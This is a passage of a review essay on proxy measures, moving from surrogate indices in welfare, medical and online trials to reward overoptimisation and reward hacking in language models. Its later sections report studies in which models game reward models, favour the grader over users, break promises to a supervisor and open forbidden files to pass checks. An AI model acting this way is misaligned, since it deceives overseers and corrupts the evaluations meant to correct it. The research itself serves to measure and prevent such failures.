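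Athey and colleagues then set aside Riverside's long-run results. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to estimate how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predict employment over nine years, ignoring who had received the programme. They applied the resulting formula to data from Riverside's first few quarters. The table shows their results, in percentage points, and two tests of their assumptions.

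| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Forecast from the surrogate index | Surrogacy gap | Comparability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Assuming after six quarters that the effect would continue unchanged would have given a forecast of 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure. The index gave a forecast of 6.1 because the data from the other three sites showed how much early employment tends to persist. Its earnings forecast of $239 a quarter was also close to the true figure.

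The forecast had a smaller standard error than the trial's own estimate because the index leaves out chance variation in later employment. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 35%, but the standard errors it reports for employment, 0.6 and 1.2 points, imply a reduction of about half. A standard error measures only uncertainty due to chance and does not include errors caused by a false assumption.

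Part of this accuracy was easy to achieve because the 36-quarter average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. For the other 30 quarters, the figures imply a forecast effect of 5.0 points against a true effect of 5.3, which is still very good. The index forecast 4.2 points after three quarters and 6.1 after six, and Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already knew the true effect.

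The surrogacy gap in the table is the difference in long-run employment between programme and control participants in Riverside who had the same early records and background. It should be zero if surrogacy holds. With one quarter of early records, the gap was 5.2 points, so most of the effect did not show up in the early data. With six quarters, it was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with a true gap of 2 points.

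The comparability gap is the difference between people in Riverside and similar people at the other sites. With six quarters of data, Riverside residents worked 1.1 points less than their early records predicted, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Comparability therefore failed, but the forecast was still accurate, probably because the gap was similar in the programme and control groups and so cancelled out.

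The forecast depends heavily on both assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data would be compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4; without comparability, the range would be from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-run results in several trials, so that a new forecast does not rest on one success.

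### Programmes that lower the proxy first

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, so the benefits appeared early. A longer training programme can lower people's early earnings because they are in class instead of at work.

Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, ran a similar test on Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. They forecast earnings in the fourth year from earnings and employment in the second and third. The trial estimated a gain of $15.30 a week, but the surrogate index forecast $7.05. They had randomly split a single trial into two samples, so comparability held by design and the error could not be due to systematic differences between the samples. Surrogacy failed, since among people with the same early records, those in the programme earned about $8.60 a week more than the others.

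Hung and Chen's explanation is that the index did not distinguish between two sources of low early earnings. In ordinary data, low early earnings often reflect low ability, which also lowers later earnings, but in Job Corps they were partly an investment in later earnings. A correction based on whether people had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language raised the forecast to $16.43. Its standard error was $7.92, so the close match may be partly luck.

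An agency that used such an index to choose between programmes would tend to favour those that bring earnings forward, much as investors in Stein's model reward managers who do so. It could make this mistake even if every programme reported its results honestly.

In a small trial, passing a statistical test for bad proxies is weak evidence that a proxy works. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) tried a deliberately useless proxy on a job-training experiment with 445 people. It forecast the programme's effect on 1978 earnings from 1975 earnings, which the programme could not have changed because it had not yet begun. With final outcomes available for a fifth of the people, the forecast missed 92% of the effect on average, but the test detected the bad proxy in only 15% of 500 random splits of the data. With half the outcomes available, it did so in 37%.

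### Nine trials in developing countries

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the surrogate index on nine trials that had followed people for 5 to 20 years. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan. For each trial, they hid the later outcomes, learned from the control group how early measures predicted those outcomes, and then forecast the treatment's effect. They tried five prediction methods, each with and without data on people's circumstances before the trial.

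Every method's forecasts were too low on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations of the outcome. The average effect in the trials was 0.105 standard deviations, so the average forecast was roughly half the true effect or less.

The index was least accurate when effects were large. When a trial found an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the index forecast about 0.09. Some of this gap is due to noise, since the trials' estimates are uncertain and the largest will include some that are too high by chance. But this noise would not make the forecasts too low on average.

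The most plausible explanation is that the early measures missed some of the ways in which the treatments helped. Deworming might raise adult income through both schooling and social skills, and an index that includes only schooling would miss the gains from social skills. Bernard and colleagues also blame the prediction methods for pulling people's forecasts towards the average. This is less convincing, because predictions vary less than real outcomes in any regression, even when surrogacy holds and the forecast effect is correct.

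They looked for other warning signs:

- **Complexity.** Forecasts for programmes with several parts, or with content that varied between people, were too low by 0.093 on average, compared with 0.016 for simple ones. With only 16 treatments, this difference could be chance.
- **Time.** Errors seemed to grow with the number of years between the last early measure and the outcome, but again the evidence was inconclusive.
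- **Correlation.** The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes for individual people ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, and it had no clear relation to how well the index forecast the treatment's effect.

The result for correlation matters most to anyone choosing a proxy, because correlation across people is often the only evidence they have. A measure can accurately predict who will do well and still not capture what the treatment changes. The Massachusetts study of high schools used a more relevant correlation, between a school's effect on the proxy and its effect on earnings.

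Treating the forecast as a reasonable lower bound on the benefit, as Bernard and colleagues suggest, is risky for any single programme. The errors of their preferred method averaged −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so if they follow a bell curve, about three forecasts in ten would be too high. Effects can also fade. The therapy in Pakistan reduced depression by 39 percentage points after one year but by only 5 after seven. In Uganda, the grants had significant effects after two and four years, but the control group had largely caught up by the ninth year.

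The forecasts also looked too certain. Their standard errors averaged 52% of those in the trials, so a policymaker could easily have trusted the biased forecast more than the unbiased trial result. A forecaster in practice would probably do even worse, for two reasons. First, these forecasts used an index fitted to the same trial's control group, so comparability was much easier to satisfy than it would be with data from elsewhere. Second, researchers tend to follow people for a decade only when the early effects were promising and seemed likely to last.

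### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors are a sign of a higher risk of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them with the drugs encainide, flecainide or moricizine would save lives.

*Preliminary report* (1989) describes the trial's unusual first stage, in which researchers gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and used portable heart monitors to see whether the extra beats went away. One of the drugs worked in 1,727 patients (75%), and only these patients entered the main trial, where researchers randomly assigned them an active drug or a placebo. Every patient in the main trial had therefore already improved on the proxy before researchers began to count deaths.

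After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

The proxy failed without anyone gaming it. The heart monitors were accurate and the drugs did suppress abnormal heartbeats, but doctors had chosen the drugs for their effect on the proxy, which was enough to cause the failure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of problem causal failure.

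The extra beats may be a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death. If so, suppressing them would neither help nor harm patients. The additional deaths mean that the drugs must also have harmed patients in some other way, which the researchers could not determine.

Adding more early measures might not have helped. Fainting, heart failure, non-fatal heart attacks and several other non-fatal problems were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups, so a surrogate index that combined them with the heart recordings would still have given little warning. The clearest sign of harm was death itself, and the remedy that Athey and colleagues recommend works only if at least one of the measures reflects the harm.

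Moricizine stayed in the study longer, and a second trial, CAST-II, tested it separately. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not receive it. The researchers stopped CAST-II early too, after calculating a less than 8% chance of eventually finding a survival benefit.

### Short experiments at technology companies

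Online companies make this kind of forecast thousands of times a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities who met for a one-day workshop. The platforms' standard problem is to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a new ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later. A large platform runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months.

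The experts largely agreed that a change which helps in the short run seldom hurts in the long run. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could find no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. A change to notification badges at Pinterest raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. Some effects of extra advertising on the music service Pandora more than doubled between the second month and the end of the first year.

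They also found that elaborate indices seldom do much better than an early value of the final measure itself, such as this week's daily users as a forecast of daily users in six months. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested such simple forecasts on 200 Netflix experiments. Conclusions drawn after 14 days agreed with those after 63 days about 95% of the time. But the early forecast identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. The agreement rate can be high even when the forecast misses many good changes, because it also counts experiments in which neither analysis finds an effect.

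In a few kinds of experiment, the early effect does later reverse, most clearly with clickbait. Facebook removed several quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users, including one that penalised clickbait. After a month these users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy". Watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's.

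These cases come closer to gaming than anything in the medical or job-training trials. People write clickbait headlines to get clicks, and a platform that ranks by clicks rewards them for it. In another example from the workshop, a company's own staff could game the proxy. If past experiments show that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, a team could send every user a notification once every seven days, which would raise day-7 engagement but make it a poor predictor of day-60 engagement.

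A forecast can also be too high when early gains in the historical data led to further investment. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021), by researchers at Microsoft, considers this problem. If a company gave extra support to customers whose spending had started to rise, the growth produced by that support will be attributed to the early rise in the index. The forecast for a new treatment will then include the same growth, even if no extra support follows.

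The claim that reversals are rare is based on a selective sample, because companies usually end an experiment quickly if the early results are very good or very bad. A less patient company might have cancelled YouTube's change after three weeks. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that companies' long experiments tend to test their most important changes.

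They conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Even a few such experiments can show whether a proxy is working, although a company needs many more to learn a good index from experiments alone. The result may also apply only to changes similar to those tested. An index that works for notifications could be very misleading for a ranking algorithm, and even for notifications it could be out of date after a few years.

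### Training centres that the proxy pays

In the GAIN trial, nobody's benefits or job depended on the surrogate index, which Athey and colleagues calculated decades later. The CAST patients could not choose how many extra heartbeats they had. These trials show whether a proxy forecast a particular treatment's effect on the final outcome, but they show little about how people would behave if they knew that decisions about them depended on the proxy.

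Under the US Job Training Partnership Act, the government rewarded local training centres for trainees' success in the labour market at or shortly after the end of training. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith found that these early measures were only weakly related to the programme's long-run effects, and sometimes negatively. They also found that centres responded to the standards. Centres could do so by admitting the applicants most likely to score well, but the researchers estimated that this practice made little difference to efficiency.

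A weak relation between the proxy and the outcome may have causes other than the rewards. The Job Corps result suggests that early earnings can be a poor proxy for the value of training even when nobody is paid for raising them. To test whether gaming weakened the relation, Courty and Marschke propose in *A General Test of Gaming* estimating the correlation between the measure and the true goal before and after the organisation starts using the measure. A fall suggests gaming, and they found evidence consistent with a fall in a public-sector organisation.

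Other things can change at the same time as the reward, so a randomised trial would give stronger evidence. The government could randomly choose which centres to pay according to trainees' early earnings and which to pay a fixed amount, then follow both groups of trainees for years. The Kenyan phone experiment randomised the rewards for raising a proxy, but it had no later outcome to measure.

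## Experiments that optimise language models against a proxy reward

Researchers can test how increasing optimisation pressure affects a proxy much more easily with language models than with long-run trials. They can increase the pressure in small steps and score the same answers on both the proxy and a stand-in for the final outcome. In several of these experiments, both scores rose at first, but then the stand-in score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

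### Gold and proxy reward models

Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Checking their scores against people's real preferences at every stage of optimisation would take a huge number of human judgements. To avoid this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth.

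Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, which the optimisation never used.

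They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the language model unchanged and works like choosing the best of 100 teaching programmes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado. From the first answer to the second, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single questions give erratic results like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

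### Two curves with a peak

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so d is about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. They found that these formulas fitted the gold reward R well:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

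reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the original model. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β determines how quickly that gain falls with further optimisation. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for a best-of-n search. A forecaster who measures the gold reward at d = 1 and draws a straight line from the origin will be far too optimistic:

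| d | Answers to choose from | Gold reward | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 | 3.00 |

The peak lies at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With the same values of α and β, the reinforcement-learning curve would not peak until d reached about 20. In practice, α and β differ between methods, and reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n to raise or lower the gold reward. A value of d that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

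Normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold reward, because gold reward would then keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal failure. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better because this was true of all the answers in its training data. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data.

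### What a forecaster must know to see the turn coming

The proxy score continues to rise after the gold score peaks, so it does not reveal the peak. A forecaster needs gold scores for some of the optimised answers, measured precisely enough to show that the gold-score curve is bending.

In the example above, the gold reward is 0.4375 at d = 0.5 and 0.75 at d = 1. Those two values are enough to calculate that the peak is at d = 2. But if the first measurement is too low by 0.03, the same calculation puts the peak at d = 3.4. A developer who relied on that estimate would pick from over 250,000 answers instead of about 150, and get a gold reward of 0.52 instead of 1.

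The forecaster also has to know the shape of the curve. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer who had measured several small proxies could estimate where the peak would be for a larger one. Making the language model five times larger hardly moved the peak. But these results come from GPT-3 models, which are much weaker than current ones, and the researchers warn that the curves may no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

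Two proxies with the same largest error can produce differently shaped curves of true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies, each with a largest error of 0.9, in a small model that allows exact calculation. One proxy overrates poor answers that are rare at first, and true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 before falling to 0.40. The other overrates an answer that is already common, and true reward falls from the start.

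For best-of-n, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use an identity that shows exactly which errors matter:

average true quality of the winner = ∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

Here u is an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at that rank. As n grows, the weight n · uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the highest ranks. With 64 answers, about half the winners come from the top 1%. A small search can therefore miss a fault confined to the top 0.1% as easily as it could miss the rare data errors among the teaching programmes. Good results for n up to 100 can't rule out a fall in true quality at larger n.

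### How preference data limits the gain

A proxy trained on more comparisons should survive more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much more. They model the true quality of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that is relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit.

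The formula resembles the one for choosing the best of many programmes, because the best of n draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log n) better than the mean, and allowing a divergence of K is roughly like allowing a choice among e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the developer can only expect it to be average.

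Suppose p is 0.01. With 600 comparisons, the gain cannot exceed 2.3σ, and any divergence beyond 2.6 is useless. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the maximum gain less than doubles, to 4.2σ, and the divergence limit rises to 8.7. In best-of-n terms, the smaller dataset supports a search through about 34 answers and the larger one about 16,000.

Aouad and colleagues then tested how the gain depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached for each dataset size.

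Peak height grew linearly with √(log M), as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 80% for a formula using √M and 57% for one using M. The √(log M) formula explained at least 97% of the variation for all three proxies with error-free labels, and about 95% to 96% when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

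The data clearly show steeply diminishing returns, but the exact formula is less certain. Log M explained 99.0% of the variation in the first case, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. Each fit also used only ten dataset sizes and two adjustable parameters.

A developer could use the law to estimate how much a larger dataset would raise the peak, but not to decide when to stop optimising. The researchers found each peak by checking the gold reward. The theory suggests stopping at a divergence of about log(pM), but a developer is unlikely to know p. The researchers also did not train a language model against the proxies. They used best-of-n sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers.

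### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy was cruder than a reward model, which starts with some relation to quality. It rewarded legal citations, legal jargon and length, whether or not the answer was right. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero.

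The flat true reward hides a collapse. A right answer earned +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. On 320 test questions, the results before and after training were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong answer | 40.0% | 3.7% |
| No answer in the required form | 10.0% | 89.1% |
| Average true reward | 0.10 | 0.04 |

A developer who watched only the average would have seen little change, because right and wrong answers disappeared together. If a missing answer had been scored the same as a wrong one, the average would have fallen from 0 to −0.86. Even a measure based on the correct answers can fail to reveal gaming if its scoring rule penalises some failures, such as missing answers, too lightly.

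The model's final answers may have been missing because they were cut off, not because it had learned to avoid answering. It could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the instructions told it to put the answer last. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold, and by the end of training most responses filled the limit. Sahoo and Shenk could not distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require a new test with a higher limit. They also ran the experiment only once, with a single model.

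The warning score was meant to measure how lawyerly a response looked. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, so it could no longer separate good responses from bad. The score depended mostly on response length, which the proxy also rewarded.

### Models that side with the grader

In these experiments, researchers know which outputs the proxy overrates, but not whether the model has learned anything about the proxy itself. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever earns a high score behave identically as long as the scoring is right, but they may behave differently once the scoring changes or stops.

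In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated system that scores its work. They trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated the new belief as fact, because a model might doubt a belief that was only stated in the prompt, or recognise that it was being tested.

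A single belief would not have been enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it, it may have concluded that users like that style too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

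grader gap = share of code in style f when the grader prefers f − share in style f when users prefer f

In other pairs of copies, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law replaced the users. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither was better.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. In conflicts between two other parties, such as users and EU law, the gap changed little. This counts against the explanation that later stages were just better at learning from the documents.

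The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives figures for a test of honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then cannot finish its coding task without it. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
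|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A developer who tested the late model under a grader that rewards honesty would see it break its promise 9% of the time, and could badly underestimate how often it would do so under a different grader. This violates the comparability assumption behind surrogate indices, because the relation between test behaviour and later behaviour depends on what the model believes about the scoring.

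Two checks support the method. It usually identified the party that the researchers had trained a model to please. It also found a larger average grader gap in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. That model's gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second such model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

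The upward trend comes from one training run of one model family. It was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two. The documents may also have changed more about the model than the intended belief. At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies of the model is therefore better evidence than either percentage alone.

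### The gold reward is also a model

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured reflects differences between two reward models' scores, and the gold model has faults too. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 answers was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles. The gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than "A sponge", which a person who knew the riddle would have ranked first of the two.

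Their experiment therefore does not measure any gap between the gold reward and what people want. It may also understate the difference between the proxy and human judgement, because both reward models used the GPT-3 design and could share mistakes. Optimisation that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores and so looks like progress.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve with a different kind of proxy. They trained models to write answers that meet lists of criteria, using a cheap language model as the judge. A stronger model from another company graded answers to separate test questions. On hard medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%.

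They point out that a constant bias in either judge could not produce this pattern. A judge that is always ten points too strict shifts the whole curve down but does not bend it. But a bias that grows as the answers change could bend it, and the stronger judge might have such a bias. To address this, they examined which criteria the cheap judge had wrongly marked as met and how the answers had changed. Both suggested the model had learned formulaic shortcuts.

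Some tasks need no gold model because a program can check the answers. Gui and colleagues used such tasks to test 13 reward models on five kinds of question, with 32 answers to each question. In only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and question type, all in Python programming, were the answers with the highest proxy scores right less often than average. In one of these six, accuracy peaked when the reward model chose between 2 answers, then fell by 6 percentage points as the number of answers grew. In three others it fell from the start, by up to 17 points.

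This suggests that harmful over-optimisation is less common than the 2022 curves imply, at least under light optimisation. But the best of 32 corresponds to a d of only 1.6, where the curve in the worked example is still rising. In a separate test with up to 256 answers to each maths problem (d = 2.1), none of four reward models showed a clear fall when given both the question and the answer. Reinforcement learning can reach much higher values of d than either test.

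### Ensembles and divergence limits

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that an answer has to score well on all of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), cautious ways of combining the scores, such as using the lowest one, prevented any visible fall in gold reward under best-of-n sampling. Simple averaging did not prevent the fall when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small penalty on KL divergence to prevent it completely.

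An ensemble of reward models reduces only the errors that its members do not share. Suppose five reward models each make an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, and all of them score long answers 0.5 too high. Averaging their scores cuts the standard deviation of the random error to about 0.45, but long answers still get an extra 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that a larger ensemble converges on the bias its members share. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023), ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from the earliest stage of training did better than those whose members differed only in the last stage.

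Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence and acted like stopping training early. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a model trained with a penalty did much better than one trained without it. Both findings can be true if the run without a penalty went well past its peak, where stopping early helps a lot. In the same 2025 paper, the penalty made results worse when the reward model was deliberately pessimistic.

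A limit that is too strict gives up real gains. In *ODIN* (2024), where models gamed the reward by writing longer answers, a heavier penalty kept the length down but also lowered the model's win score. No limit works for every proxy. Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty completely ineffective, and Sahoo and Shenk's legal model collapsed despite being trained with a KL penalty.

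Changing the proxy during training can reduce the decline. Yang and colleagues dropped a random part of each list of criteria at every step, so that no single shortcut would always raise the reward. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 16 points from its peak when they dropped about half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points when they dropped none. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy k times during training would add βd log k to the final gold reward. This assumes that each new proxy is as good as the first, which they did not test.

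Other methods use a small amount of gold data to decide how hard to optimise. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) tunes the strength of optimisation on a few questions with gold scores, or with known solutions in subjects such as maths. Gui and colleagues used half the questions in each task to choose a cap on n and the other half to test it. In the six bad programming cases, the cap raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points over best-of-32 sampling. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was under 1 point because most needed no cap.

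Ranking accuracy is how often a reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one. It predicted which cases needed a cap on n, the number of answers searched, almost as well as the special test of the top scores did. A developer with a few hundred checked answers can therefore get a useful warning from this standard measure. But choosing a safe n still requires checking the answers the proxy ranks highest, and for a search through 10,000 answers that means generating thousands of answers to each test question.

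## Predicting when a model in training will start to exploit its reward

A model is reward hacking when it scores well on its training reward without doing the intended task. A developer who could forecast when hacking will take over could stop training, reorder the training problems or fix the scoring before it does. Waiting until the hacking is obvious can be too late, because it can spread quickly. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a model on number puzzles and told it not to open a file that contained the hidden target number. The share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

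### How SimHack simulates a training run

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict the onset of reward hacking before training begins. It defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

Their models learn to write Python code for programming problems. Code earns the full reward if it passes a complete set of tests, but also if it passes a weaker check. In most of the runs, the weaker check was a test function that the model could write itself. In the others, it was the examples printed in the problem, which a program can pass by returning memorised outputs. Every attempt counts as correct, hacking or other, and SimHack tracks the probability of each for every problem:

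1. Before training, sample many answers from the model to estimate its starting probabilities on each problem.
2. Take the problems that the training plan schedules for the next step, and draw random outcomes from their probabilities.
3. Shift the probabilities on all the problems to reflect those outcomes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the plan, and record when half of the attempts are hacks.

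SimHack estimates how much a successful hack on one problem shifts the chance of hacking on the others. It bases these estimates on reference runs, which are real training runs, usually on a smaller and cheaper model.

An attempt has more influence on training the further its reward is above the average for the same problem, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and code earns 3.5 if it passes and 0.5 if it runs but fails. A single hack among 15 failures is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If eight of the other attempts solve the problem honestly, the same hack is only 0.9 standard deviations above it. Hacking should therefore spread faster on problems the model rarely solves.

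SimHack applies the shifts to log odds instead of probabilities, so hacking can stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common. Suppose the model starts at 30% correct, 2% hacking and 68% other on a problem. If the log odds of hacking relative to "other" rise by 2 and nothing else changes, hacking reaches 13%. Another rise of 2 takes it to 53%.

Each simulated run is different because the outcomes are random. SimHack simulates each plan 100 times, which gives a distribution of onset steps.

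### How accurate the forecasts were

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs, but their main test used only some of them. They fitted SimHack on 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same training plan. They then forecast when a 4-billion-parameter model would start to exploit its reward under eight plans that differed in problem order, learning rate or number of attempts per problem. They repeatedly split each plan's 10 real runs in half, and used one half to check both SimHack's forecast and one based on the other half.

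| | Forecast from five real runs | SimHack |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 23.5% | 11.3% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual onset | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Average loss for the 20th percentile of onset | 8.3% | 7.9% |

If the median onset is at step 150, an error of 11.3% is about 17 steps. SimHack can estimate the median more accurately than five real runs of the same plan, because onset varies so much by chance that five runs give only a rough estimate.

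The average includes one plan, with a low learning rate, on which both methods had zero error. Hacking probably never reached half of the attempts in this plan's runs, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset. Without this plan, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

A developer who wants to stop training in time needs to know about early onsets more than typical ones. The last row of the table therefore scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset, with a larger penalty for forecasts that are too late than for those that are too early. SimHack was hardly better than five real runs on this measure.

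The forecasts save compute if the developer wants to compare many plans. The 10 reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. The 133 GPU-hours don't include the starting probabilities, which required 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about 20 times as many as the larger model produces in an average training run. The developer needs these answers only once per model.

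### Why the starting rate is not enough

A much simpler method would be to measure how often a model hacks before training and assume that a higher rate means an earlier onset. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) found such a relation in a very controlled setting. The company rewarded a 1-billion-parameter model for including an arbitrary word in stories about an ancient forest, without telling it about the reward. A word that appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start reached half of them after 11 steps. One that started at 1.6% took 18 steps, and two that started at 0.3% and 0.5% took about 45. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16%, was at 48% and still rising when training ended at step 100, so a low starting rate delayed the hack but did not prevent it.

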